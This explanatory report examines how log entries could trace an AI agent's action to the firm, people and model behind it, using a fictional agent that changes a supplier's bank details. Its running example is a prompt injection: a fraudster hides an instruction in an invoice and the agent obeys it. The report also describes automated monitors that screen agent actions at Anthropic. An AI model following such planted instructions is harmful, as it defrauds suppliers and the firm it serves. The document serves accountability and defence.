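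Theft is another problem. *Back to the Future*, a NIST blog post on agent identity, warns that many tokens and keys work for anyone who obtains them. It recommends an addition to OAuth that makes the sender prove it also holds a matching secret key.

*Observability for Delegated Execution in Agentic AI Systems* (2026) proposes a log that connects every action to the delegation under which it was taken. An investigator could then list all the agents that acted under one delegation and separate the main agent's actions from those of its sub-agents. Suppose a fraudster hid an instruction in an invoice, and run-4417 followed it. The log would still attribute the resulting change to Alder's delegation, because the agent was using Alder's authority. The supplier would then know which firm to contact, but not whether anyone at Alder wanted the change.

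Withdrawing authority is harder when several principals share an agent. The 2026 survey *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* describes a system, VERA, that can cancel one grant of authority while the agent keeps working under another. If Alder cancels its grant but another firm does not, the agent's name alone won't show whose authority it was using, so the log has to identify the grant as well.

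NIST has not yet issued a standard for agent identity. Its February 2026 paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, asked whether an agent's identity should be fixed or last only for one task, and whether to tie it to particular hardware, software or organisations. The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to Identiverse's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*. In a later blog post, NIST staff wrote that agents need their own identifiers and credentials, bound to the identity of the user or system operating them.

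NIST staff want to build on OAuth and on SPIFFE, which gives identities to running software. They also mention newer work such as WIMSE, for software that operates across several systems, and Transaction Tokens, which would pass details of the authorisation along a chain of calls. The IETF is developing both. According to the project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* ("SI" stands for "Super Intelligence"), NIST was still collecting comments in November 2026 and had not decided whether to build a demonstration.

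### A mandate under the firm's vLEI

A finance director with a vLEI role credential can already sign an instruction on her firm's behalf. GLEIF's *Agentic AI in Payments* (September 2026), a working paper that does not represent the foundation's official position, proposes an Agent Mandate Credential that she could issue to an agent. The credential would state what the agent may do, any limits on amounts, which parties it may deal with and how long the mandate lasts.

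In GLEIF's example, a chief financial officer authorises an agent to carry out currency transfers up to a set limit. The agent sends the payment provider each instruction together with the mandate and the credentials that connect it to the officer and the firm's LEI. The provider makes the payment only after checking this chain and confirming that nobody has revoked the mandate and that the transfer is within the limit. Each action leaves a signed record.

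In the supplier's case, the log might gain:

`LEI: Alder's code | role: finance director | mandate: 0071 | signed by: run-4417`

This entry is the most useful to an outsider, because the supplier can look up Alder in the public LEI register. The agent also has its own key, so its signature differs from the finance director's.

The paper puts more weight on the agent's authority than on its identity. Any part of an agent can change, so it is hard to say what a permanent ID would identify. GLEIF's contributors argue that it may be enough for now to know who controls the agent and what it is allowed to do. That is enough to find the firm, but it would be less helpful to Alder in working out which of twenty agents with similar mandates had malfunctioned. The paper also lists as unfinished work how to prove that the agent acting now has the configuration that the officer authorised.

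A mandate can't show everything that has happened since the officer signed it. If Alder allows an agent to spend $100,000 a day and it has already spent $90,000, the credential still shows a limit of $100,000. Someone has to keep the running total and check for revocations. The paper considers giving this job to the firm's bank, the payment network, an identity provider, a payment start-up or the firm itself, and notes that each has commercial reasons to want it. Saving the results of earlier checks would make payments faster, but a revoked mandate might then keep working until the saved result expired.

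GLEIF has not yet defined the credential's data format. Payment providers also need a standard way to check the chain, which the paper calls "the critical adoption dependency". The paper leaves open whether an agent could pass its mandate on to a sub-agent or whether each sub-agent would need its own.

Chris Hood, of Nomotic, also uses LEIs in his drafts for an Agent Transfer Protocol (AGTP), which are individual proposals that the IETF has not endorsed. In June 2026, Hood's *AGTP Identifier Chain* proposed sending both an agent's ID and its owner's ID with every request. In October, his *AGTP Binding to the Legal Entity Identifier (LEI and vLEI)* removed the owner's ID from the request. The recipient would instead use the agent's ID to find a signed document that contains the owner's LEI. A supplier that had saved only the agent's ID would need that document to still be available when an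 investigation took place.

### A pseudonymous code from a registry

Alder may not want every website its agents visit to know who sent them, for example when they are comparing suppliers' prices. Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu (2026) describe a way to withhold Alder's name unless there is a reason to disclose it. An agent would register with an independent registry, which would link the agent to its principal and issue a pairwise pseudonymous identifier (PPID). This code is specific to one pair of parties, so each website would receive a different one. The design came from an August workshop attended by 25 people from universities, AI companies, standards and regulatory bodies, and industry.

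Hadfield and colleagues compare the code to a licence plate, which means little until someone looks it up. The registry could also hold a profile of the agent that lists its principal, its permissions, who approved them, and its components. The supplier could ignore the code when an agent browses its catalogue, check that the code exists before accepting an order, and ask for part of the profile before allowing a change of bank details.

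Under this design, the supplier depends on the registry's answer. Hadfield and colleagues say counterparties could trace an agent by sending requests to the registry. They also suggest leaving sensitive data with a neutral party that would release it only through legal process, after an agent had caused harm. The supplier might then need a court order to learn Alder's name. They believe the design would not require new legislation, but it is unclear what else would oblige a registry to answer or to keep accurate records.

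The CAT's customer code, the CCID, also hides the customer's name, but it stays the same whichever broker the customer uses. Suppose that Alder's agent deals with three companies:

| Company | Code if each principal has one, as in the CAT | Pairwise code |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier | 88417 | K7Q2 |
| Bank | 88417 | M3X9 |
| Shipping company | 88417 | T5B1 |

The companies can't use pairwise codes to combine their logs and build up a picture of Alder's business, but an investigator who collects the logs can't use the codes to connect the entries either. If a fraudster's agent made one small change at each of fifty companies, the investigator would see fifty codes with no apparent connection. A registry could perhaps confirm that they all belonged to one principal without naming it, which would help the investigator decide whether to seek a court order. Hadfield and colleagues do not discuss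 this step.

Regulators using the CAT don't need it, because its central database holds both the orders and the CCIDs, which brokers never see. An agent registry would hold codes and principals but not necessarily any record of what the agents did. Those records would stay in the logs of every website the agents had visited.

China has built a national system that also separates an agent from its principal's name. He, Shan and colleagues, several of whom work for bodies that run the system, described it in *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (2026), before a public launch planned for the third quarter of 2026. An individual proves her identity to a service of the Ministry of Public Security, which checks her face. The ministry sends a reference number, but not her name, to the State Information Center, another government body, which links the number to her agent's public key. To trace the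 agent, a legal authority must get the number from the Center and then the name from the ministry. For companies, the system checks the national register of organisations instead.

The reference number is pairwise, but websites see the agent's public address instead. That address is the same everywhere, so websites can still compare their logs. He and colleagues acknowledge that this makes an agent's activity easier to connect across services.

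### Copies, forks and short-lived agents

In a simple case, the supplier could get from its log to Alder in these ways:

| Design | Who issues the identifier | What binds it to Alder | What the supplier sees | Who can find Alder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instance ID | The company running the AI system | Alder's customer account there | A code for the system and instance | The AI company |
| Delegation token | Alder's login server | The server's signature | A web domain, the subject and the agent | The supplier, if it can establish who controls the domain |
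| Agent Mandate Credential | An officer of Alder | Signatures leading up to GLEIF | Alder's LEI, the officer's role and the mandate | Anyone, in the LEI register |
| PPID | An independent registry | The agent's registration | A code | The registry |

If Alder runs ten copies of an agent with one key, every signature leads to Alder but none shows which copy acted. In China's system, sub-agents that use their parent's connection to the service also use the parent's key, so investigators can trace an action only to the group, according to He and colleagues. To avoid this, Reid and colleagues recommend IDs that distinguish otherwise identical instances.

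The supplier can still identify the firm from a shared key if only Alder has that key. The greater danger is that someone else runs a copy of the agent. If a contractor leaves with the agent and its key, the contractor's actions will appear to be Alder's until Alder revokes the key. One precaution in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* is to keep service credentials with an intermediary instead of giving them to the agent. Someone who copied the agent's files would then not also get the credentials.

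Chan and colleagues would let a saved session keep its ID when the user reopens it. If the user returned to an earlier answer and continued in two directions, each branch would get a new ID linked to the original. The system itself would get a new identifying code after further training. A user could break these links by pasting an old conversation into a new session, or by combining two hosted agents in her own program, which the companies running the agents would not detect.

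A fork may also get a new owner. In the June draft, Hood requires a new agent ID when ownership changes, so that an investigator doesn't attribute the previous owner's actions to the new one. But this works only if someone reports the change.

Hadfield and colleagues want IDs to work for agents that exist for 20 milliseconds as well as for 20 years. Registering a 20-millisecond agent with an outside body could easily take longer than the agent exists. If Alder's agent created 10,000 helpers an hour, the registry would have to process 240,000 registrations a day. GLEIF's paper raises a similar concern about credentials that need a new third-party check at every step.

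Alder would find it more practical to register once and issue short-lived credentials to the helpers itself, as a login server can do with delegation tokens. The supplier could then trace an action to Alder without relying on Alder's honesty, but it might need Alder's records to learn which helper took the action and which agent had created that helper. Alder would need to keep those records long after the helper had stopped running, and the supplier would have to trust Alder to report them honestly.

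### A vendor's agent and a user without an LEI

Suppose Alder pays an invented vendor, Ledgerly, to run the agent that handles its invoices. The supplier may then need to contact both companies. An instance ID would probably lead to Ledgerly or to the AI company that supplies it. A mandate signed by Alder's finance director would lead to Alder. A delegation token could identify both, with Alder as the subject and Ledgerly's agent as the actor. The profile that Hadfield and colleagues propose could also include the agent's provider and its principal.

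Both firms should appear in the entry with their roles, much as the CAT distinguishes an account's owner from the people who may trade in it. Even then, the entry may leave out other parties. Thomas Hardjono of MIT, whose analysis appears in GLEIF's paper, counts five in a typical payment by a consumer's agent: the consumer, the AI provider, the cloud provider, a payment company and a bank. He finds their obligations unclear by default. Reid and colleagues recommend that the parties agree in advance who is accountable for what, so they don't have to find one decisive actor afterwards.

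If Ledgerly holds the signing key, it could sign an action that Alder never requested, and the log would still show Alder's mandate beside that action. GLEIF's paper favours large firms keeping their own keys, though many smaller firms would probably prefer to have a host keep theirs.

Suppose a retired teacher uses an agent to order from the supplier. She can't get an LEI for personal shopping, so she can't issue a mandate under a vLEI. An instance ID would lead to the AI company, which may know little more than her email address and payment card. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) proposes that a person use her own identifier to sign a credential for her agent, with stated permissions and an expiry date, which she could revoke early. The supplier would know that the holder of her key had authorised the agent, but someone would still have to connect that key to her legal identity. A registry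 or a government service like the one in China could do this.

Many consumers may not bother with separate credentials for their agents. NIST staff point out that a website may struggle to tell an agent from its user if the user has given the agent her password. They expect people to keep sharing passwords unless the secure method is also easy.

Someone who wants to avoid being found could pay another person to register the agent. A court could then trace the agent correctly to the person who registered it and still have the wrong person, just as the CAT would lead to a relative whose account a dishonest trader had used. He and colleagues expect this because, they argue, every system that requires real names has produced a black market in verified accounts.

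### Privacy and central control

Whoever controls a registry may be able to find out who runs which agents. A personal agent may book medical appointments, plan journeys and answer private messages, so records of its activity could reveal far more than a list of share trades. Chan and colleagues warn that criminals could steal a database linking IDs to users and that governments could force companies to disclose it. Websites could track an ID much as they track a browser with cookies. Even without a name, the times and details of an agent's actions might identify its user. Companies could also use such records to rank users and unfairly deny some of them service.

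Hadfield and colleagues respond by limiting when agents need IDs. People must show identification to open a bank account but not to pay in cash. Similarly, agents might need an ID to open an account, rent AI chips or make biological materials, but not to read a web page. Pairwise codes would make tracking by websites harder. But neither safeguard will help if a government can order the registry to hand over all its records.

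He and colleagues argue that dividing the information between two agencies makes abuse harder. A thief or dishonest official at one agency would have only half of what is needed to name a principal. A legal authority would have to make two separate demands, each of which could leave a record. They acknowledge that this protection is limited, because both agencies belong to the same state and only law and policy prevent it from combining their data. The system also does not notify people whom the authorities trace, and no oversight body can currently combine the two agencies' logs to check for abuse.

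Cryptography could provide stronger protection by dividing the power to reveal a name among several parties, so that nobody could reveal it until enough of them cooperated. He and colleagues concede that this would resist abuse better, but they expect the state would appoint the parties anyway. They think a country whose courts can't restrain the tracing authority should not use a system like theirs, but they do not decide whether China is such a country.

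This privacy makes it harder for victims to identify who is responsible. In the Chinese system, the supplier could not find the principal on its own and would have to persuade the authorities to do so. Tracing an agent registered abroad could be harder still. He and colleagues argue that a country with a strong rule of law should refuse tracing requests from a country without one unless the requests meet its own standards. They predict that this would split the agent economy between the two kinds of country.

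The privacy objection is much stronger for individuals than for companies, whose names and registration details are often already public. It would be reasonable to require companies' agents to show an LEI or a national company number when they move money or change payment records. Individuals' agents could use pairwise codes that a registry may resolve only under a court order. Companies would lose some commercial secrecy, but their agents could still compare prices without identifying themselves.

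### How much of this is in use

According to Hadfield and colleagues, Cloudflare, which handles traffic for many websites, reported in July 2026 that more than half of internet traffic was non-human and that requests from AI agents had risen by more than 1,700%. These figures show that agents are spreading quickly, but they don't measure how many agents a website could trace to a firm.

The payments industry is probably furthest ahead. Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, which involves Cloudflare, Microsoft and others, and Mastercard's Agent Pay have processed transactions for agents since December 2025, according to GLEIF's paper, which doesn't give the number of transactions. In Visa's protocol, agents sign their requests so that merchants can distinguish approved agents from other software. Card networks also have an advantage because banks already know their cardholders and merchants. They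 only have to connect the agent to an existing customer, whereas the supplier accepted a request through its portal from a firm it did not know.

There is less evidence for the other designs. The Agent Mandate Credential still lacks a data format, and the PPID registry is a workshop proposal. He et al. wrote before the Chinese system launched, so they report no usage figures. Registration was voluntary at the time, but they expect pressure to register to grow as more services require it.

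Without waiting for any of these designs, the supplier could require an account for any software that changes bank details, and check each customer's legal name when opening the account. It could also give the customer's agents different credentials from those of its staff. The entry for 02:14 would then lead to Alder and show that an agent had made the change. This would work for a portal with a few hundred regular customers, but not for a public website that any agent can visit.

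## Which person should the entry name, and does the name settle responsibility?

Suppose the supplier traces the 02:14 change to Alder and calls to ask who was responsible. Alder can look up run-4417 in its own records, but several people had a part in what the agent did that night. Nadia, an accounts clerk, started the run at 18:00 and told the agent to update the supplier records. Tom supervised the company's agents until 02:00, when Ruth took over. Mei, an engineer, wrote the agent's standing instructions and chose its tools. Farid, the head of payment systems, is the agent's internal owner, meaning he decides what Alder uses it for and when to retire it. The finance director answers for the whole payments business.

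### What each person can know and change

| Person | What they probably know | What they can change |
|---|---|---|
| Nadia, the user who set the goal | What she asked for and why | The task, or whether it runs at all |
| Ruth, the supervisor on duty | The alerts and approval requests on her screen | Whether the agent carries on |
| Farid, the internal owner | Why Alder uses the agent and what it has access to | Its permissions and who supervises it |
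| Mei, who configured it | How its instructions, tools and limits fit together | Those settings, usually for later runs |
| The finance director | That agents handle supplier payments | Budget, staffing and policy |

Nadia may not have known that the agent could edit bank details. Mei knew it could, but didn't know that Nadia had started it that evening. Ruth could have stopped it at 02:13 if her screen had shown a reason to.

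In a larger company, Mei's row might cover half a dozen people. Li (2026), in *Agent Accountability in the Real World*, a blog post for the security firm Orange Cyberdefense, points out that an agent may choose its next command but cannot get itself a server or a cloud account. Someone selected the model and someone set the objective, and others may have supplied the tools, removed safety controls or decided how long the task could run.

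The right person to ask therefore depends on the question. Nadia can explain what the agent was supposed to do, Farid or Mei can explain why it could change account numbers, and Ruth can explain why nobody stopped it. If the supplier can have only one contact, Farid is probably the best choice, because he can reach the others and his role doesn't pass to someone else every eight hours. For an agent that works only while its user sits in front of it, the user would be a better choice.

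The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), also suggests separate duties for the leaders who decide what agents may do, the teams that build them, the security staff and the employees who use them. It describes how the accountancy firm PwC Singapore divided these duties for a system that drafts reports. The owner of the use case remains accountable for responsible use, the developers maintain the prompts and handle changes of model, and the users must review each draft before relying on it. A question about a faulty prompt therefore goes to the developers, not to the employee who was using the system.

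### A code in every entry or a dated register

Alder could write the supervisor's staff code into every log entry, much as CME Group requires an operator ID on every futures order. Or it could leave the entries as they are and keep a register of who supervised each agent and when.

If the entry contains a code, an investigator can read the answer from the log, even if Alder has since replaced its staff rota. But any mistake gets copied, so if Ruth had swapped shifts with a colleague without telling anyone, thousands of entries from that night would carry the wrong code. Alder also loses control of the code after sending it to the supplier, who could use it to track one employee's working hours.

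A register needs only one row for each assignment, so Alder can correct a mistake in one place. It can include all five roles without making the log entries longer, and it stays inside the company. But after an incident, a manager could edit a single row to shift the blame to somebody else. Each row should therefore also show when it was written, and a correction should be a new row that leaves the old one visible.

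If a row gives a start time $s$ and an end time $e$, it applies to an action at time $t$ when

$$s \le t < e$$

The end time itself belongs to the next row, so an action at exactly 02:00 leads to Ruth and not to both supervisors.

Combining the two methods would probably work best. Nadia's part in the run doesn't change, so her code can go into the entry, perhaps as the subject of a delegation token. Supervisors change during a run, so they belong in the register. If someone approves a particular action, that person's code should go into the entry for that action, because they made a decision about it and weren't just on duty.

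### The shift change at 02:00

Here is Alder's register of supervisors for the night:

| Supervisor | From | Until | Row written |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tom | 18:00 | 02:00 | 17:52 |
| Ruth | 02:00 | 10:00 | 01:58 |
| Joan | 10:00 | 18:00 | 09:55 |

An investigator who looks up 02:14 finds Ruth. The register needs end times as well as start times in case nobody takes over a shift. If Ruth had been ill and Alder had found no replacement, a register with only start times would show Tom starting at 18:00 and Joan at 10:00. The investigator would conclude that Tom was still on duty at 02:14, although he had gone home. End times would show that nobody was supervising the agent from 02:00 to 10:00.

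That gap is useful evidence, and Alder should not fill it in afterwards with the name of whoever should have been there. The next question is why the agent was running unattended. Farid's role as owner doesn't depend on shifts, so the register still leads to someone who can answer.

Alder could also prevent such gaps by having its software check the register before each sensitive action. IMDA recommends blocking actions by default when the people who should approve them are unreachable. Stopping an agent halfway through a job can cause problems, such as paying an invoice twice when the job restarts. Alder might therefore let the agent keep reading and drafting overnight but block any change to bank details until a supervisor arrives.

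Even without a gap, the handover can mislead an investigator. Suppose the agent opened a fraudulent invoice at 01:50 and an alert appeared on Tom's screen at 01:55. He left it for Ruth, who didn't see it until 02:20. The register correctly lists Ruth as the supervisor at 02:14, when the agent made the change, but the alert came during Tom's shift. The investigator should therefore look up everyone who supervised the run since 18:00, not just Ruth.

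It would help if Alder made the handover stricter by keeping Tom on duty until Ruth confirmed that she had taken over and seen the open alerts. If she confirmed at 02:06, his row would end then and hers would begin. If she confirmed only at 02:20, Tom would still have been the supervisor at 02:14, so he should not leave before she confirms.

### What current rules require

IMDA's Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI comes closest to describing such a register. Singapore's government launched it on 22 January 2026 (MDDI, *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, 2026), and IMDA issued version 1.5 in May after comments from more than 60 companies. The framework recommends that organisations give each agent a unique identity, issue and track all identities centrally, and record each delegation of authority and whether an agent is acting independently or for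 a particular user. Under the framework, users should not be able to give an agent more access than they have themselves.

However, IMDA allows an organisation to tie an agent's identity to "a supervising agent, a human user, or an organisational department". Alder could satisfy this by listing its payments department, but an investigator would still need the staff rota to identify the person. If Alder listed a supervising agent instead, the investigator would have to look up that agent's supervisor too. The framework is also only guidance, so ignoring it does not in itself break the law.

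The EU's AI Act is binding but covers fewer systems. Article 26 applies to "deployers", roughly the firms that use an AI system, when the Act classifies that system as high-risk. They must assign oversight to "natural persons who have the necessary competence, training and authority", and give those people the support they need. A supervisor without the power to stop the system would not meet that test. Deployers must also keep any automatic logs they control for at least six months, but the Act does not generally require those logs to show who was supervising.

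The Act makes an exception for systems that identify people at a distance, for example by their faces. Article 12 requires the logs of these systems to identify the people who verified a match, and the Act normally requires at least two people to do so. The supplier would want this kind of entry because it shows who checked a particular result. But Alder's payments agent would probably not count as high-risk, because the high-risk list covers uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, not routine dealings between a wholesaler and its suppliers.

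These duties are also not yet in force. Article 26 was due to apply to the listed high-risk uses from August 2026. An EU amendment that took effect in July postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices, the National Law Review reported that month.

The UK's Senior Managers regime makes senior executives responsible for specific parts of a financial firm. Parliament created it after the 2008 financial crisis, when regulators had struggled to hold senior bankers personally to account. It has applied to banks since March 2016 and now covers most financial firms. Each senior manager has a written statement of responsibilities, and banks and other large firms must keep a map that shows how responsibilities fit together. The public Financial Services Register shows who has held an approved senior role and when. If a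 bank's payments agent caused harm, a regulator could use these documents to find the executive responsible for that part of the business, even if the bank's log contained no names.

Identifying that executive does not establish that she did anything wrong. To penalise her for a breach by the firm, a regulator must show that she was responsible for the activity concerned and did not take the steps that someone in her position could reasonably be expected to take. For example, in April 2018 the bank TSB moved its customers to a new computer system that a sister company had built, and many lost access to their accounts. Regulators fined the bank £48.65 million in 2022. A few months later the Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises banks, fined TSB's former chief information officer £81,620. He had not written the software, but his job included overseeing the supplier, and the regulator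 found failings in how he had done so.

In the United States, FINRA's *2026 annual regulatory oversight report* (December 2025) covers AI agents as a new topic. FINRA warns brokers about agents that act without human approval, exceed their authority or are hard to audit, according to InvestmentNews' *FINRA flags GenAI, cyber fraud, and sales practices in 2026 regulatory agenda*. For generative AI more widely, FINRA describes firms keeping logs of prompts and outputs and having people check the results regularly, according to Debevoise's *FINRA's 2026 Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025). The law firm Snell & Wilmer argues in *FINRA's 2026 Oversight Report Signals a Supervisory Reckoning for Autonomous AI* (2025) that a broker's supervision and record-keeping duties change materially once a system can act as well as write. But FINRA's annual reports do not create new legal duties.

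FINRA's Rule 3110 requires brokers to assign every registered employee to a supervisor. Brokers must also record the names of all supervisors and the dates when each held that role, and keep the record for at least three years. The rule doesn't require them to list a supervisor for an AI agent, because an agent is not a registered employee. Adding one would be a fairly small change for a broker that already follows the rule, although dates alone would not show who was on duty when the agent took a particular action.

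### How many agents can one person supervise?

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has published some of the few figures on how many agents a company runs. Its main internal platform was running roughly 30,000 research and engineering agents at any given moment in August 2026, as Soni reported in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*. The company had about 5,300 employees on 30 September, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026). That is nearly six agents per employee, even if every employee is working at once.

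Agents also run at night and at weekends. A week has 168 hours, so filling one supervisor's post around the clock takes 168 ÷ 40 = 4.2 people who each work 40 hours. About 56% of Anthropic's employees are technical staff, according to Financial Express' *From AI agents to IPO ambitions*. The table uses these figures to show how many agents each supervisor would have:

| Who takes turns supervising | On duty at any time | Agents per supervisor |
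|---|---|---|
| All 5,300 employees | About 1,260 | 24 |
| All technical staff | About 710 | 42 |
| One in ten technical staff | About 70 | About 420 |

The last row is probably the most realistic of the three, because the first two assume that people do nothing but supervise agents. All three are calculations, not Anthropic's own staffing figures, and they leave out agents on its other platforms. Some of the agents may need little attention. In Claude sessions with employees, agents spend 80% of the time waiting for a person to reply, according to Inc. Russia.

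People could not approve every action. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Anthropic analysed more than a billion agent decisions in August, or about 373 per second. Even if the whole company worked in shifts to approve them, each person on duty would have less than three and a half seconds per decision.

Anthropic therefore leaves most of the checking to software. An automated monitor screens every action before the agent carries it out, and it blocked about one in 47,000, or roughly 21,000 during the month. Another system flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for more automated review, and about 50 of those cases reach a person. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced these measurements in September as a way to show outsiders how well the company oversees its agents. The figures show that supervision on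 this scale depends on software choosing the right 50 cases.

Even employees who direct their own agents can't keep up with them. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) found in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that such agents worked six hours in August for every hour that employees worked. In research teams the ratio was 19 to one, according to Financial Express. Non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents produce. Anthropic uses AI far more heavily than most companies. A wholesaler like Alder might have only 20 agents and one supervisor, but even there a name in the register does not prove that anyone was watching.

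Companies can reduce the load by focusing human review on risky actions. Dayos, a software company described in IMDA's framework, sorts internal IT requests by how much harm a mistake could do, whether anyone could reverse it and whether a person could realistically check each step. An agent handles 60% of request types or volume on its own, and a designated reviewer checks a sample every two weeks. For another 30%, an engineer must approve the agent's proposed fix. The agent does not handle the remaining 10%. By those criteria, Alder should not have let its agent change a supplier's bank details without approval.

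But an approval is a weaker check if the supervisor pays little attention to the request. If Ruth approved 200 requests in an hour, she had an average of 18 seconds for each. IMDA suggests tracking how quickly supervisors respond and how often they reject or alter what the agent proposes, because very fast responses and few rejections may mean that they are approving requests without properly reviewing them. If Alder kept those figures, an investigator could use them to judge whether Ruth had really checked the request.

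### Many hands and the moral crumple zone

Alder faces what the political theorist Dennis Thompson called the problem of many hands. In *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980), he observed that so many officials contribute to a government's decisions that it is hard to say who is morally responsible for the result. He preferred to ask what each person had contributed and whether that person had an excuse, such as not knowing or having no choice, rather than blame whoever is at the top or the whole group.

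The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum applied this idea to software in *Accountability in a Computerized Society* (1996). She discussed the Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation machine that gave six patients massive overdoses between 1985 and 1987. Faulty software, missing safety hardware, inadequate testing and the manufacturer's poor response to early reports all contributed. Nissenbaum worried that when no individual is the obvious culprit, nobody answers for the harm. An AI agent makes this worse, because some of the people involved may work for the vendor or the company that trained the model.

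Putting one name in the record can blame the wrong person. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that a human operator can absorb the blame when an automated system fails, even if the operator had little control over it, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. One of her examples is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice blocked its speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots had to fly by hand in conditions for which automation had left them little practice. Accounts that concentrate on the pilots' mistakes can miss how the design of the system contributed to them.

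Ruth could be in the same position, with dozens of agents to watch and only a few minutes to catch up after a handover. A Drexel University professor cited in Inc. Russia also warns that when a system works reliably for months, employees get used to checks that rarely change anything. When the system fails, their employer still expects them to step in and answer for the mistake.

Ruth's name can instead be the start of an inquiry, because she can say what she saw and direct the investigator to Tom, Nadia or Mei. But this depends on the investigator asking her, and a manager who wants to close the case quickly may stop at her name, especially if the next name would be his own.

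The supplier can seek compensation from Alder without showing that the employee was at fault, as the passenger did in the Air Canada case. According to GLEIF's working paper on payments, organisations remain responsible when they deploy agents, and existing law can assign liability provided the parties can prove who delegated what.

A company's liability may not protect its employees from other consequences, though. In March 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. Uber soon settled with members of the victim's family. Prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against the company, but they charged the safety driver, who had been looking at her phone. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received probation. Federal investigators had criticised both her inattention and Uber's weak safety procedures and poor oversight of its drivers. Uber had also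 cut the crew of each test car from two people to one.

Recording several roles would make it harder to blame only the person on duty. But five names could bring back the problem of many hands, in which each person blames the next, unless the register also shows what each of them had the power to decide. For supervisors, it should include how many agents they were covering, which alerts reached them and whether they could stop the agent. If Ruth was watching 420 agents and had received no alert by 02:14, those details would help clear her, and the investigator could ask Farid why he had given her so many.

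## How could the entry identify the model behind the action?

Alder's records can lead an investigator to Nadia, Ruth, Farid and the others, but the entry doesn't identify the language model that chose to change the supplier's bank details at 02:14.

The investigator has practical reasons to identify the model. If a fraudster hid an instruction in an invoice and the model followed it, other firms that use the same model may be vulnerable to the same attack and need a warning. She can also retest the model with the same invoice to see whether it repeats the mistake, which would help to divide responsibility between Alder and the model's developer. If the model changes the details in 40 of 100 trials with Alder's written instructions and in 38 of 100 with another firm's, the weakness probably lies in the model. If the second figure is 1 in 100, Alder's instructions are the more likely cause.

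### From a product name to a hash

Suppose that Alder's agent uses a model from an invented developer called Tarn. The log could identify the model in any of these ways:

| Type of name | Example | What it stands for |
|---|---|---|
| Product name | Tarn Assistant | A service that may use several models |
| Alias | tarn-large | Whichever version Tarn currently offers under that name |
| Dated version | tarn-large-2026-08-14 | One release |
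| Hash of the weights | 5be1…c07d | One exact file |

An alias lets Alder get each new version without changing its software. But Tarn can point "tarn-large" at a new version overnight, so an investigator who requests that alias a month after the action may be testing a different model.

A dated version solves that problem but may not identify the exact model that ran. A company that runs a model can save money on memory by storing its weights, the numbers it learned in training, less precisely. This is called quantisation. It slightly changes the model's answers, but the company may keep the same version name. The entry could reveal the change by including a hash of the file that holds the weights. The kind of function that brokers use to disguise tax numbers can also turn this large file into a short string, the hash, which changes if even one number in the file does.

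OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that standardises monitoring data, has separate fields for the model that the software requested and the model that responded. In the examples in *Gen AI*, OpenTelemetry's list of these fields, the software requests "gpt-4" and "gpt-4-0613" responds. If Alder recorded only the requested model, its log would contain an alias. The list has no field for a hash of the weights. The conventions may also change, since OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* gives their status as "Development".

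### What else shaped the action

The same model can behave very differently in two firms' agents, because each firm chooses the tools and writes the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before each task. The model's name, like the trading agent's code, stays the same when the prompt changes.

Sampling settings add chance to a model's output. A model writes in short pieces of text called tokens and calculates a probability for every possible next token. A setting called temperature controls how often the software picks a less likely one. Somebody may also have fine-tuned the model, changing its weights by training it further on extra examples.

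OpenTelemetry has fields for the system prompt, the tools and the sampling settings, but not for fine-tuning. It warns that prompts may contain sensitive information, and it recommends leaving out the optional details of tool definitions by default because they can be long. An investigator may therefore find a tool's name in the log without the description that the model relied on. Alder could avoid this by storing each version of its prompt and tool list once and putting only a hash of each in the log.

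One task may also involve several models. To save money, Alder's software might send easy steps to a small model and harder ones to a large one:

| Time | Step in run-4417 | Model that responded | Response code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 01:50 | Summarise the invoice | tarn-small-2026-05-02 | r-881 |
| 02:13 | Decide what to do about it | tarn-large-2026-08-14 | r-902 |

The large model ordered the change, but it may have done so because the small model's summary presented the fraudster's instruction as a genuine request. A single model field for the whole run would hide this. Each response therefore needs its own record, and the entry for 02:14 should include the code of the response that ordered the change:

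`02:14 | run-4417 | bank details | changed | response: r-902`

`r-902 | requested: tarn-large | responded: tarn-large-2026-08-14 | prompt: 71ac | tools: 0d3e | temperature: 0.7 | weights: 5be1…c07d`

No single party can fill in all of this. The table uses "provider" for the company that runs the model and sells access to it, which may or may not be the developer:

| Information | Who can supply it |
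|---|---|
| Model requested, prompt, tools and the settings that Alder sent | Alder |
| Version that responded, quantisation, and any prompt or routing that the provider added | The provider |
| Hash of the original weights | The developer, or anyone with the file if the weights are public |
| Fine-tuning | Whoever did it |

Even with a complete record, the investigator can't replay the action exactly. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, sent 100 prompts to several providers and to their own copies of two small models, always selecting the most likely token. The providers' outputs never exactly matched the local ones, probably because of hardware and software differences. The investigator therefore has to run many trials and compare how often the mistake occurs.

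### Whether the provider serves the model it names

Alder's log gets the name of the responding model from the provider, which usually offers no proof. A provider makes more money if it charges for a large model and secretly runs a smaller one. The log may also name the wrong provider, even when no one is being dishonest. OpenTelemetry warns that its provider field "may differ from the actual model provider", since many companies offer other developers' models through the same kind of interface.

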